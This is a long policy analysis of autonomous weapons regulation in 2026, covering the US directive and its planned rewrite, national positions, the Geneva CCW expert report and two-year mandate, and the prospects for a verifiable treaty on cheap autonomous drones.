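Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is, because the Pentagon won't discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense wrote that this could be because no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or because officials had waived it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked later that year, a spokesperson again declined to comment on any particular weapon.

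The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A weapon that receives a waiver must still undergo testing and legal review, but no group of officials has to check the results together before it is fielded. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish waivers.

Engineers can also build and demonstrate an autonomous prototype before the first review, because formal development begins only after an early design stage and "fielding" excludes tests and exercises. This is sensible, since reviewers need evidence, but by then an army may have spent heavily on the weapon and want to keep it.

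### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, including commercial and open-source models, and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change.

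Its definition of controllability could greatly affect cheap drones. A controllable system is one whose operation and results people can monitor, and on which they can "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone with no radio link, but a looser one might allow it if officials monitored results across many flights and corrected the software between them. The updated directive could settle which reading applies to weapons.

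Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident in a hastily fielded system, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result.

The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no sign of a published update, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain guidance on autonomous weapons that the public won't see. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have advanced their own rules.

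The Pentagon has moved faster on buying drones. By July it had created a single manager for uncrewed systems, who takes precedence over everyone except the secretary and deputy secretary on acquisition matters, according to a memo quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). In November it issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

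### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star commander and get cheap drones and robots to troops faster. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and companies to adapt the machines together in short cycles, as Ukraine does. (U.S. Southern Command had set up a separate regional body with almost the same name in April.)

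The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing drone office that CSIS saw as a natural core for such a command, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027.

A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the head of the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The plan needs legislation, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. They describe the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines.

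The command's name is misleading because the command will also cover remotely piloted drones. Its published mission statement does not give it power to approve weapons that select their own targets. However, its short development cycles could strain the review process. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Developers who update a drone's software every few weeks would have to check each time whether the new version needs another review.

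### Ukraine's restriction

Ukraine is under much more pressure than the United States to use autonomous weapons, but it officially forbids them from making the final decision to attack. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would also ban terminal guidance, which Ukraine now fits to drones on a large scale. The rule presumably allows software to steer a drone to its target but not to choose the target.

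Ukrainian officials have at least considered going beyond the stated restriction. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, publicly described fully autonomous attack drones as a logical next step. By July 2026, as defence minister, he had acknowledged tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. The tests are hard to reconcile with the restriction unless it covers only regular use or a person still approves each attack. Ukraine doesn't seem to have announced a formal change.

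### Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and Britain

**Russia** has told the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. Its programmes include the V2U and Molniya drones. CSIS says the V2U's developers don't face the ethical and regulatory limits that Western developers do.

**China** supports a ban on a very narrow category of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 position paper for the talks listed five characteristics of fully autonomous lethal weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that searches a road for ten minutes and then shuts down would probably fall outside the definition, and so might China's own Blowfish A2.

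Israel holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that human judgement has a role throughout their development and use. Its Harpy drone fits this position because people choose the target profile in advance. Turkey also accepts control that isn't constant or direct. The Kargu-2's Turkish maker says a human operator carries out its precision strikes, and disputes the claim that the drone acted autonomously in Libya.

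British policy sounds stricter. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". But in 2024 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear what this position excludes. For example, it may or may not cover the automatic mode of the Phalanx guns on British warships.

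All five governments can therefore support human control without giving up the weapons they already have. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia, Israel, Turkey and Britain were also among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva in November 2026.

### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and most other NATO members but not Russia or China. The endorsing states promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses such as weapons, thorough testing, training for operators, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, and like the directive, the declaration does not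 ban any weapon. No outside body checks whether states comply.

International summits on responsible military AI have produced similar promises. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, and the United States and China were not among them.

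These agreements may help a smaller army that has no review process and needs one to copy. But they only weakly restrain the countries most likely to build the weapons, because those countries can decline to sign or decide for themselves what words such as "appropriate" mean.

### Does war loosen the rules?

Many writers expect battlefield pressure to weaken these restrictions. Small Wars Journal argues that commanders could come to see removing people from decisions as a practical necessity, and make it routine before policymakers approve it. A software update can give an existing drone new abilities within days, but procurement rules assume that a weapon stays much the same during its service life. Rivals add to the pressure. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine, so an army that waits falls behind. It recommends that American forces experiment in their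 own exercises.

The usual reply is that commanders want predictable weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a strike and may kill the troops who launched it, the danger Gallego raised. Armies also have practical reasons to limit autonomy, even without a treaty. Anduril's customers reportedly kept a person in charge of the Altius's attacks, and the Ukrainian company behind the Chasiv Yar test says it never repeated the trial.

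Both arguments have some support, but they apply to different places. Commanders have the strongest reason to want predictability when their own troops are near the target. If a drone flies deep into enemy territory, its mistakes will mostly harm the other side, including its civilians. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia posed little danger to Russian soldiers, and Ukraine's reported tests in Crimea are behind Russian lines. Commanders' self-interest may therefore keep people in charge of attacks near the front but do much less to protect civilians in a distant city.

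The pressure could also loosen practice without changing the written rules. Ukraine can keep its restriction and describe new uses as tests, and the United States can keep Directive 3000.09 and waive the senior review. Outsiders would need to know how many waivers officials had granted, and for which weapons, to tell whether practice had loosened.

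## What have the Geneva talks agreed, and why is there no treaty?

Each government decides for itself on waivers and wartime tests, and the Geneva talks are the main attempt to hold governments to common rules. After twelve years, the talks have produced a shared description of autonomous weapons and a set of non-binding measures, but no treaty. In November 2026, states agreed to spend another two years drafting, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

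The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or danger, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The alternative is a political document, such as a declaration, which a government can ignore without breaking the law. Diplomats use the word "instrument" for either, so they can draft a text without first deciding whether it will be legally binding.

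### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which they have reconvened every year since, according to Digital Watch. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are legal. Governments with very different views could accept these because the principles aren't binding and don't prohibit any weapon. A review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate anything stronger.

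In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific job of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore write the contents of a possible treaty while leaving open whether it would become one.

The Dutch chair, in den Bosch, first circulated a draft known as the "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years, and many more in informal ones. Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The number passed 70 at the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14,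 No. 2*, 2026). By early September 2026 it was 76, and 70 of those were CCW parties with a say in the decision.

Seventy out of 128 states would win an ordinary vote, but under the consensus rule a single state can block what the other 127 support. The rule also gives objectors influence over how the meetings run. When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that non-governmental organisations did not "politicise" the work or accuse any state, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If they did, Russia would treat its agreement to the rules as void.

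### How the September report describes the weapon

The experts were still working on the text on the evening of Friday 4 September, the last day of their mandate. In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. The experts adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch.

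Paragraph 25 of the report covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it, and engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. The first draft, quoted by Article 36 (2024), was simpler and covered a weapon that, after activation, can select and engage a target without further human intervention.

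Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the way the weapon engages its target, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone that could kill someone therefore counts even if its crew sends it only against equipment, such as radars or parked vehicles. Without his statement, the words about loss of life might seem to exclude such a drone. A chair's spoken understanding carries less weight than the text, so a government that wanted a narrower definition could still argue for one in later negotiations.

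In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari sees a harder problem with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary for it. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because parts that were never designed for each other can also operate together.

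Cheap drones could easily be used in this way. For example, a scout drone could film a road, software on a laptop could pick out a vehicle, and a second drone could strike it. Together the three may be an autonomous weapon even if none of them is one by itself, and the parts could change within an hour if a different scout took over the filming. Sari points out that states might then have to legally review sensors and software that aren't weapons, simply because they could contribute to an attack. It isn't clear that the negotiators intended this.

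### Prohibitions and human control

The rest of the report follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others. Most of the prohibitions apply existing law to autonomous weapons. The July 2026 draft, for example, prohibited using one if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires, according to the ICRC. The adopted version keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

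Restating existing law can still be useful if it makes an army answer a specific question, such as whether a commander could anticipate what a drone would hit. A commander whose unit had never tested its detector in poor light would have trouble showing this for a drone launched at dusk. But each government would answer according to its own reading of the law, and the report sets no error rate or testing standard.

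For weapons that aren't prohibited, the report requires "control and human judgment", the wording that replaced "context-appropriate" control. A week later, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He told delegates that it specifies how people exercise this control. It also includes steps to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

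Italy's delegate described the control as direct or indirect. Indirect control presumably includes limits that people set before launch, in which case a drone with no radio link could satisfy the report. Turkey went further, stating for the record that it reads the text as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission limits that a person has authorised, and as creating no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. France welcomed the report but listed several subjects it leaves out, including how to review a weapon that has been modified and whether a weapon may change the limits of its own mission. These omissions are important for a drone whose makers update its software every few weeks.

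### What the negotiators cut

Human Rights Watch calls the adopted report "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The table compares the report with earlier drafts, using accounts from Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and In den Bosch.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Law covered | International law in general | Humanitarian law |
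| Stages covered | Design and development as well as use | No reference to design or development |
| Ethics | A reference to ethical considerations | None |
| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature | No such limit |

The limit on targets disappeared first, between the draft of December 2025 and July 2026. The other changes came late, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

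The references to design and development matter because some choices made at those stages are hard to reverse. An engineer decides whether a drone has a radio link, and a commander who receives a drone without one can't add a way to recall it. The narrower legal scope mainly affects the use of these weapons outside war. Police and border guards must follow human rights law, which allows lethal force in far fewer situations than humanitarian law does.

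The four technical standards would have required that users know beforehand what a weapon will do (predictability), that it behave that way consistently (reliability), and that people be able to work out why it chose a target (explainability) and reconstruct afterwards how it came to attack (traceability). Traceability would have helped the investigators in Zaporizhzhia, who had a drone's files but no published record of what it had selected.

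In den Bosch had tried to save these terms by clarifying them. On 3 September he acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law or interpret them in the same way, according to a United Nations transcript. Another delegation argued that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable only enough for people to make sound judgements, according to a different United Nations transcript. Engineers usually can't fully explain why an image-recognition model labelled one shape a tank and another a tractor, so a strict explainability rule could have prohibited most weapons that use such a model. A rule requiring only adequate explanations would have allowed more of them, but the negotiators didn't keep that either.

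In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, because some states wouldn't accept the word "shall", which sounds like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" risked making states' existing duties look optional. He left the subject for future negotiations, and Austria, Belgium and Brazil all regretted the deletion.

The American delegate described his government's remaining concerns as technical. He pointed out that states belong to different treaties, so the text had to distinguish accurately between legal duties and other good practice. This concern is fair in a document that mixes the two, and it could explain the changes to verbs and to references to the law. It is a weaker explanation for cutting the technical standards, which the negotiators could have kept as good practice.

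Before the cuts, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo their progress. Afterwards, it still considered the weaker report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Both positions make sense because campaigners wanted the November conference to open treaty talks, where they could try to restore what the experts had removed.

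### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and to limit the rest. The September report comes closest to this plan on unpredictable weapons, although it no longer uses the word "unpredictable". It contains no ban on weapons that target people.

In August 2026 the ICRC offered wording for such a ban. It would cover the development and use of any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC is concerned about the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also thinks that once such weapons exist, police forces might use them and armed groups might acquire them.

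One drawback of a total ban is that it would outlaw an anti-personnel weapon even if tests showed that it harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Russia has made a version of this argument, saying at the talks that autonomy can reduce the harm of war. No public test supports or refutes Russia's claim. The ICRC's case depends less on average error rates, because the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

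### What governments wanted in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a treaty by the end of 2026, and they repeated the call in August.

A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol negotiated within one year. Austria argued in September that the technology was moving too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way. Panama doubted that another round of talks without a negotiating mandate was worth the money. If states insisted on another round, Panama would propose limiting the meetings to five days.

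**The United States** proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Its delegate had asked in September for more meetings each year, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. He argued the experts had run out of time on hard problems, such as how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. He also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about their practice, partly to build confidence. These are good reasons for a longer and better-organised process, but not for a non-binding result, because treaties on complicated subjects need careful drafting too.

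**Russia** considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion. It also raised procedural objections at the conference, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

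Turkey told the September session that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, but that it would accept a framework that records where states agree. It also opposed reading the text as requiring states to share source code or training data. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating, warned against stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses, and said that states face different security threats.

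**China** was more open than Russia or Turkey to developing new rules under the convention, but it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. China would give up fairly little by supporting new rules if they covered only the very narrow category of weapons it has proposed to ban.

**Britain, France and Germany** took different positions. France could accept a mandate to negotiate, but it recognised that others couldn't and offered to help find a mandate that everyone would accept. Germany had submitted a joint working paper with France, Belgium and Singapore, which included the option of using the CCW's procedure for new protocols. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support. It praised the CCW for combining legal, military and technical expertise, but was among the states that resisted binding rules in November.

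Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments. This might let states turn the prohibitions they already accept into law and leave the disputed technical standards as guidance. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, offered a compromise between the two sides.

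A state may block a protocol it could refuse to join because the protocol could affect it anyway. Turkey's statement in September suggests one way. Turkey hasn't joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it insisted that consenting to the report did not mean accepting the text as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If most of the world adopted a protocol, lawyers might start citing it as evidence of custom. The protocol could also make buyers and allies more reluctant to deal in the weapons, and a government that stayed out would have to keep explaining why.

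### The two-year mandate

The conference was due to finish on Friday 20 November. Delegates negotiated through the night and gave up on a treaty mandate just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, after failing to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist blames both Russia and the United States. Both accounts could be true, since Russia could have been the last to hold out against a text the United States also disliked.

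Instead, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will meet in March and August 2027. States will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to write only elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. But the new mandate still leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, which is what campaigners disliked most about the old one. States that want a treaty may make concessions for two years to keep the draft acceptable to everyone and still end up with a text that isn't binding. A single objector can also block agreement on any text.

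The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward". Campaigners considered it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Guardian noted that the CCW hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives left after a war.) That record is a reason to doubt that the next two years will end in a treaty, though the September report shows that the group can still agree on more than procedure.

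Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure that many reports used in November. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment because a government that is open to negotiations might later oppose the resulting treaty.

### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states and decides by vote, so no single country can block it. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A second followed a year later, by 166 votes to 3, and led to informal consultations in New York in 2025. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had voted for the first two resolutions but opposed this one. In October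 2026, a few weeks before the review conference, 163 states voted for that year's resolution.

These majorities show that most governments want international action, but they may want different kinds. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a state can vote for "future negotiations" without committing itself to a date or a binding result. At least 65 of the 163 states that voted yes in October were not among the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted in November.

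Besides making recommendations, the Assembly can convene a negotiating conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so the example appeals less to governments that think a treaty must include the major military powers.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves. Governments have done this twice after the CCW failed to produce the agreement they wanted. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and they finished it the following year. In 2006 a CCW review conference declined to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then began a process similar to Canada's, and governments adopted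 the resulting treaty in 2008.

Both treaties were negotiated quickly and went further than consensus would have allowed, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also withdrawn from the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An agreement without the major military powers can still change what its members do, but those members would probably not include the countries furthest ahead with autonomous drones.

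Several governments made this argument in September. Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major powers involved. India opposed any parallel set of rules, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Russia's objection is the least persuasive, because the consensus rule gives it a veto in Geneva that it would lose elsewhere. South Africa's is more significant, because it wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but still warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, saying that competing forums could deepen the divisions between states. Campaigners therefore can't assume that all the governments on their list would join a process outside the CCW.

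Panama raised the possibility of keeping the talks inside the convention by using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that had supported negotiations by September would be enough, if all of them were willing to use the procedure against the wishes of the United States and Russia. Adopting a protocol would probably still take consensus, so opponents could block a result even though they could no longer prevent formal negotiations. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to put off both Article 8 and a separate treaty until the experts finish in 2028.

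## Would a treaty slow the spread of cheap autonomous weapons?

A treaty would probably slow the spread of factory-made autonomous weapons but do much less about home-made ones. An arms company needs a factory, paying customers and usually an export licence, so its government can stop it. Somebody who loads an image-recognition program onto a camera drone needs none of these. A treaty would affect the companies only if it had rules on making and selling the weapons, and the chair removed such a rule from the Geneva drafts in September 2026.

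### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any autonomous weapon that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those weapons afterwards.

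The rule would not have stopped a company from making a drone that confuses tractors with tanks, or from selling it to an army that meant to use it near a town, because such a drone could still be lawful in a closed military zone. The draft did not mention terrorists or civilian technology, and it covered armed groups only as parties to an armed conflict, which gangs and lone attackers in peacetime usually are not.

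Another paragraph required states to take "all appropriate steps" against violations of international law involving these weapons by people under their jurisdiction. But a state could have met this duty without making it a crime to build such a weapon in a garage, because building one doesn't in itself violate the law of armed conflict.

The paragraph on manufacture was still in the June 2026 draft, which in den Bosch incorporated into a draft report in July, according to a United Nations transcript. In August the ICRC listed it among the prohibitions it said states had to keep. But in den Bosch deleted it on 3 September, in the dispute over "shall" and "should". That afternoon Cuba objected that most of the room had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought a less prescriptive version was still possible. Germany put on record that it still considers manufacture, stockpiling and transfer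 an integral part of any future negotiations, according to a United Nations transcript.

The most direct proposals about terrorists and theft came from Russia and India, neither of which was pressing for a treaty. Russia wanted to restore a sentence from 2019 under which states would consider the "risk of proliferation, and risk of acquisition by terrorist groups" when developing and deploying the weapons. India proposed a clause on preventing "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition". In den Bosch set both aside for later discussion. Neither proposal appears in public accounts of the adopted report, and Human Rights Watch notes that the report contains no references to design and development, so it probably doesn't include the Russian sentence in that form. That sentence would have been a weak safeguard anyway, because a government could consider the risks and still sell the weapons.

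The UN General Assembly has been more open about the problem but hasn't tried to solve it. It expressed concern about proliferation, including to non-state actors, in the preambles of its 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but the instructions that follow deal with reports, consultations and further talks.

### How a ban could help

Russell argues that there is no point in stopping armed groups from converting civilian drones if they can get finished weapons from a manufacturer. A ban on manufacture would close off that source. This would matter even if the software were freely available, because an arms company also provides the explosives, testing and production volume that people building their own weapons find hardest to manage.

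Some groups that could no longer get finished weapons would build their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a treaty 100 armed groups would acquire autonomous drones, 60 of them factory-made and 40 home-made. If a treaty cut off 30 of the 60, and ten of those 30 built their own instead, 80 groups would still have autonomous drones, but only 30 would have factory-made ones. The treaty would look like a near failure if judged by the total number of groups, even though it would have halved the number with the more dangerous weapons.

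A treaty could also oblige governments to make private manufacture a crime, as the conventions on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines do. Police could then arrest someone assembling an autonomous weapon without proving a plan to attack a particular place. Since owning a drone and a detector is legal and useful, the offence would have to depend on combining them with a weapon, or on intending to do so.

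Stigma is harder to measure but can affect companies even in countries that never join a treaty. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate, although the United States has not joined the treaty against them. Stigma's effect on armed groups varies more. A separatist movement that wants foreign recognition could hurt its chances by using a banned weapon, and dozens of armed groups have signed pledges with the Swiss organisation Geneva Call not to use anti-personnel mines. But stigma would have done little to deter Islamic State, which advertised its atrocities.

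All of this works better before the weapons are common. In their August appeal, which the ICRC quotes, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president urged states to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". States may have little time left to do so, because armies are already using or testing such weapons in Ukraine.

### Software, updates and who would obey

One argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons will spread regardless. O'Neill considers this inevitable because the technology is available and some users benefit from it. Fujimoto and Benz describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons, around which much of arms control was built. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development. AI advances can come from small laboratories, without the vast plants that nuclear weapons need. The technology can also change considerably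 while diplomats are still negotiating.

Russell replies that a ban doesn't have to stop the code from spreading if governments control the physical weapons. This is reasonable for finished weapons and for very large numbers of drones, but it doesn't help against someone who needs only one drone.

A more serious difficulty is that a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon. Drones with terminal guidance already carry a camera, a computer and tracking software. Under the Geneva wording, a weapon is autonomous if it is capable of selecting and engaging targets, but a drone without the necessary software arguably isn't capable of this yet. An army could therefore hold 100,000 permitted drones and convert them all on the first day of a war.

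Russell suggests designing piloted weapons so that their computers have no connection to the circuit that sets off the explosive. An engineer would then have to physically modify each drone to make it autonomous. Armies would lose some flexibility under this design, and they have shown little interest in much milder rules about updates. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon selects targets, but on 3 September the United States said it could not accept the equivalent clause.

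Opponents also argue that only law-abiding states would disarm. If Poland gave up autonomous drones and Russia didn't, the treaty would weaken Poland without making anyone in Zaporizhzhia safer. This argument is strong against a ban on every autonomous weapon but weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would leave states free to use autonomous weapons against missiles, tanks and military radars. Losing the ability to send autonomous drones against infantry would be a real disadvantage for Poland, but it could keep the weapons most useful against an armoured invasion.

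It is less clear whether such a partial ban would slow proliferation. A factory that makes autonomous anti-tank drones could reprogram them to target people too, and so could anyone who captured one and managed to alter its software. States find the narrower ban easier to accept partly because it leaves more of the weapons in existence.

### Could anyone check?

Arms control inspectors usually rely on physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to tell them apart. Two drones that differ only in software have no such physical difference to measure. Researchers are trying to determine what a neural network does from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to settle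 a dispute between governments.

Reading the software would help with some questions, such as whether a drone carries a list of target types. Ukrainian investigators reported finding such a list in Zaporizhzhia. If 1% of a stockpile of 10,000 drones carried banned software, inspectors checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the result would be valid only for that day, because the army could pass the inspection honestly and install the banned software a week later. The army would also have to let inspectors see its code, which Turkey has already ruled out.

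In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of stockpiles. An army would keep a sealed record of every strike, including what the operator saw and ordered, and would give an international body a short code calculated from the record. The code reveals nothing about the contents. If somebody later questioned a strike, the army would hand over the record, and a matching code would show that nobody had altered it since the code was submitted. This avoids exposing the weapon's software, but it can't show that the record was truthful when it was made or that the army recorded every strike. No terrorist group would take part.

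States have so far refused even a general commitment to keep such evidence, and they cut traceability from the September report. The United States had wanted to delete the paragraph calling for it, and Israel agreed, saying the standard was unclear. Pakistan replied that it could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability.

A treaty might instead regulate features that inspectors can see. It could, for instance, prohibit armed drones that have no means of receiving an order to stop. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so inspectors could have seen that they broke this rule without examining their code. The rule would also prohibit some drones that only fly to fixed coordinates, and it would allow autonomous drones that carry a radio. Still, it would be harder to evade with an overnight software update than a rule about the software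 itself.

Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which governments exchange information without agreeing to limits. These could make one army less likely to misread another's drones, but they would do almost nothing to keep the weapons from armed groups.

### Chemical weapons

Treaties can work without perfect verification, and supporters of a ban usually point to earlier ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most thorough. It has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Inspectors from its enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in 2023.

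Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons, including the sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to UN and OPCW investigators. The OPCW has also confirmed riot-control gas, which the convention forbids in warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine. One delegation at the UN urged Russia to "fully comply" with the convention, according to a United Nations transcript. The investigators also found that Islamic State had used mustard gas. (The Tokyo subway attack came two years before the convention took effect.)

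Nearly every government has given up chemical weapons, and attacks with them by armed groups have been rare. Russell cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on industrial chemicals as a model for civilian drones. The comparison is useful for bulk purchases, but there is no equivalent check on copies of a program. An inspector can compare the amount of a chemical that a plant buys with the amount in its products, and a state could similarly ask why somebody needs 5,000 small drones.

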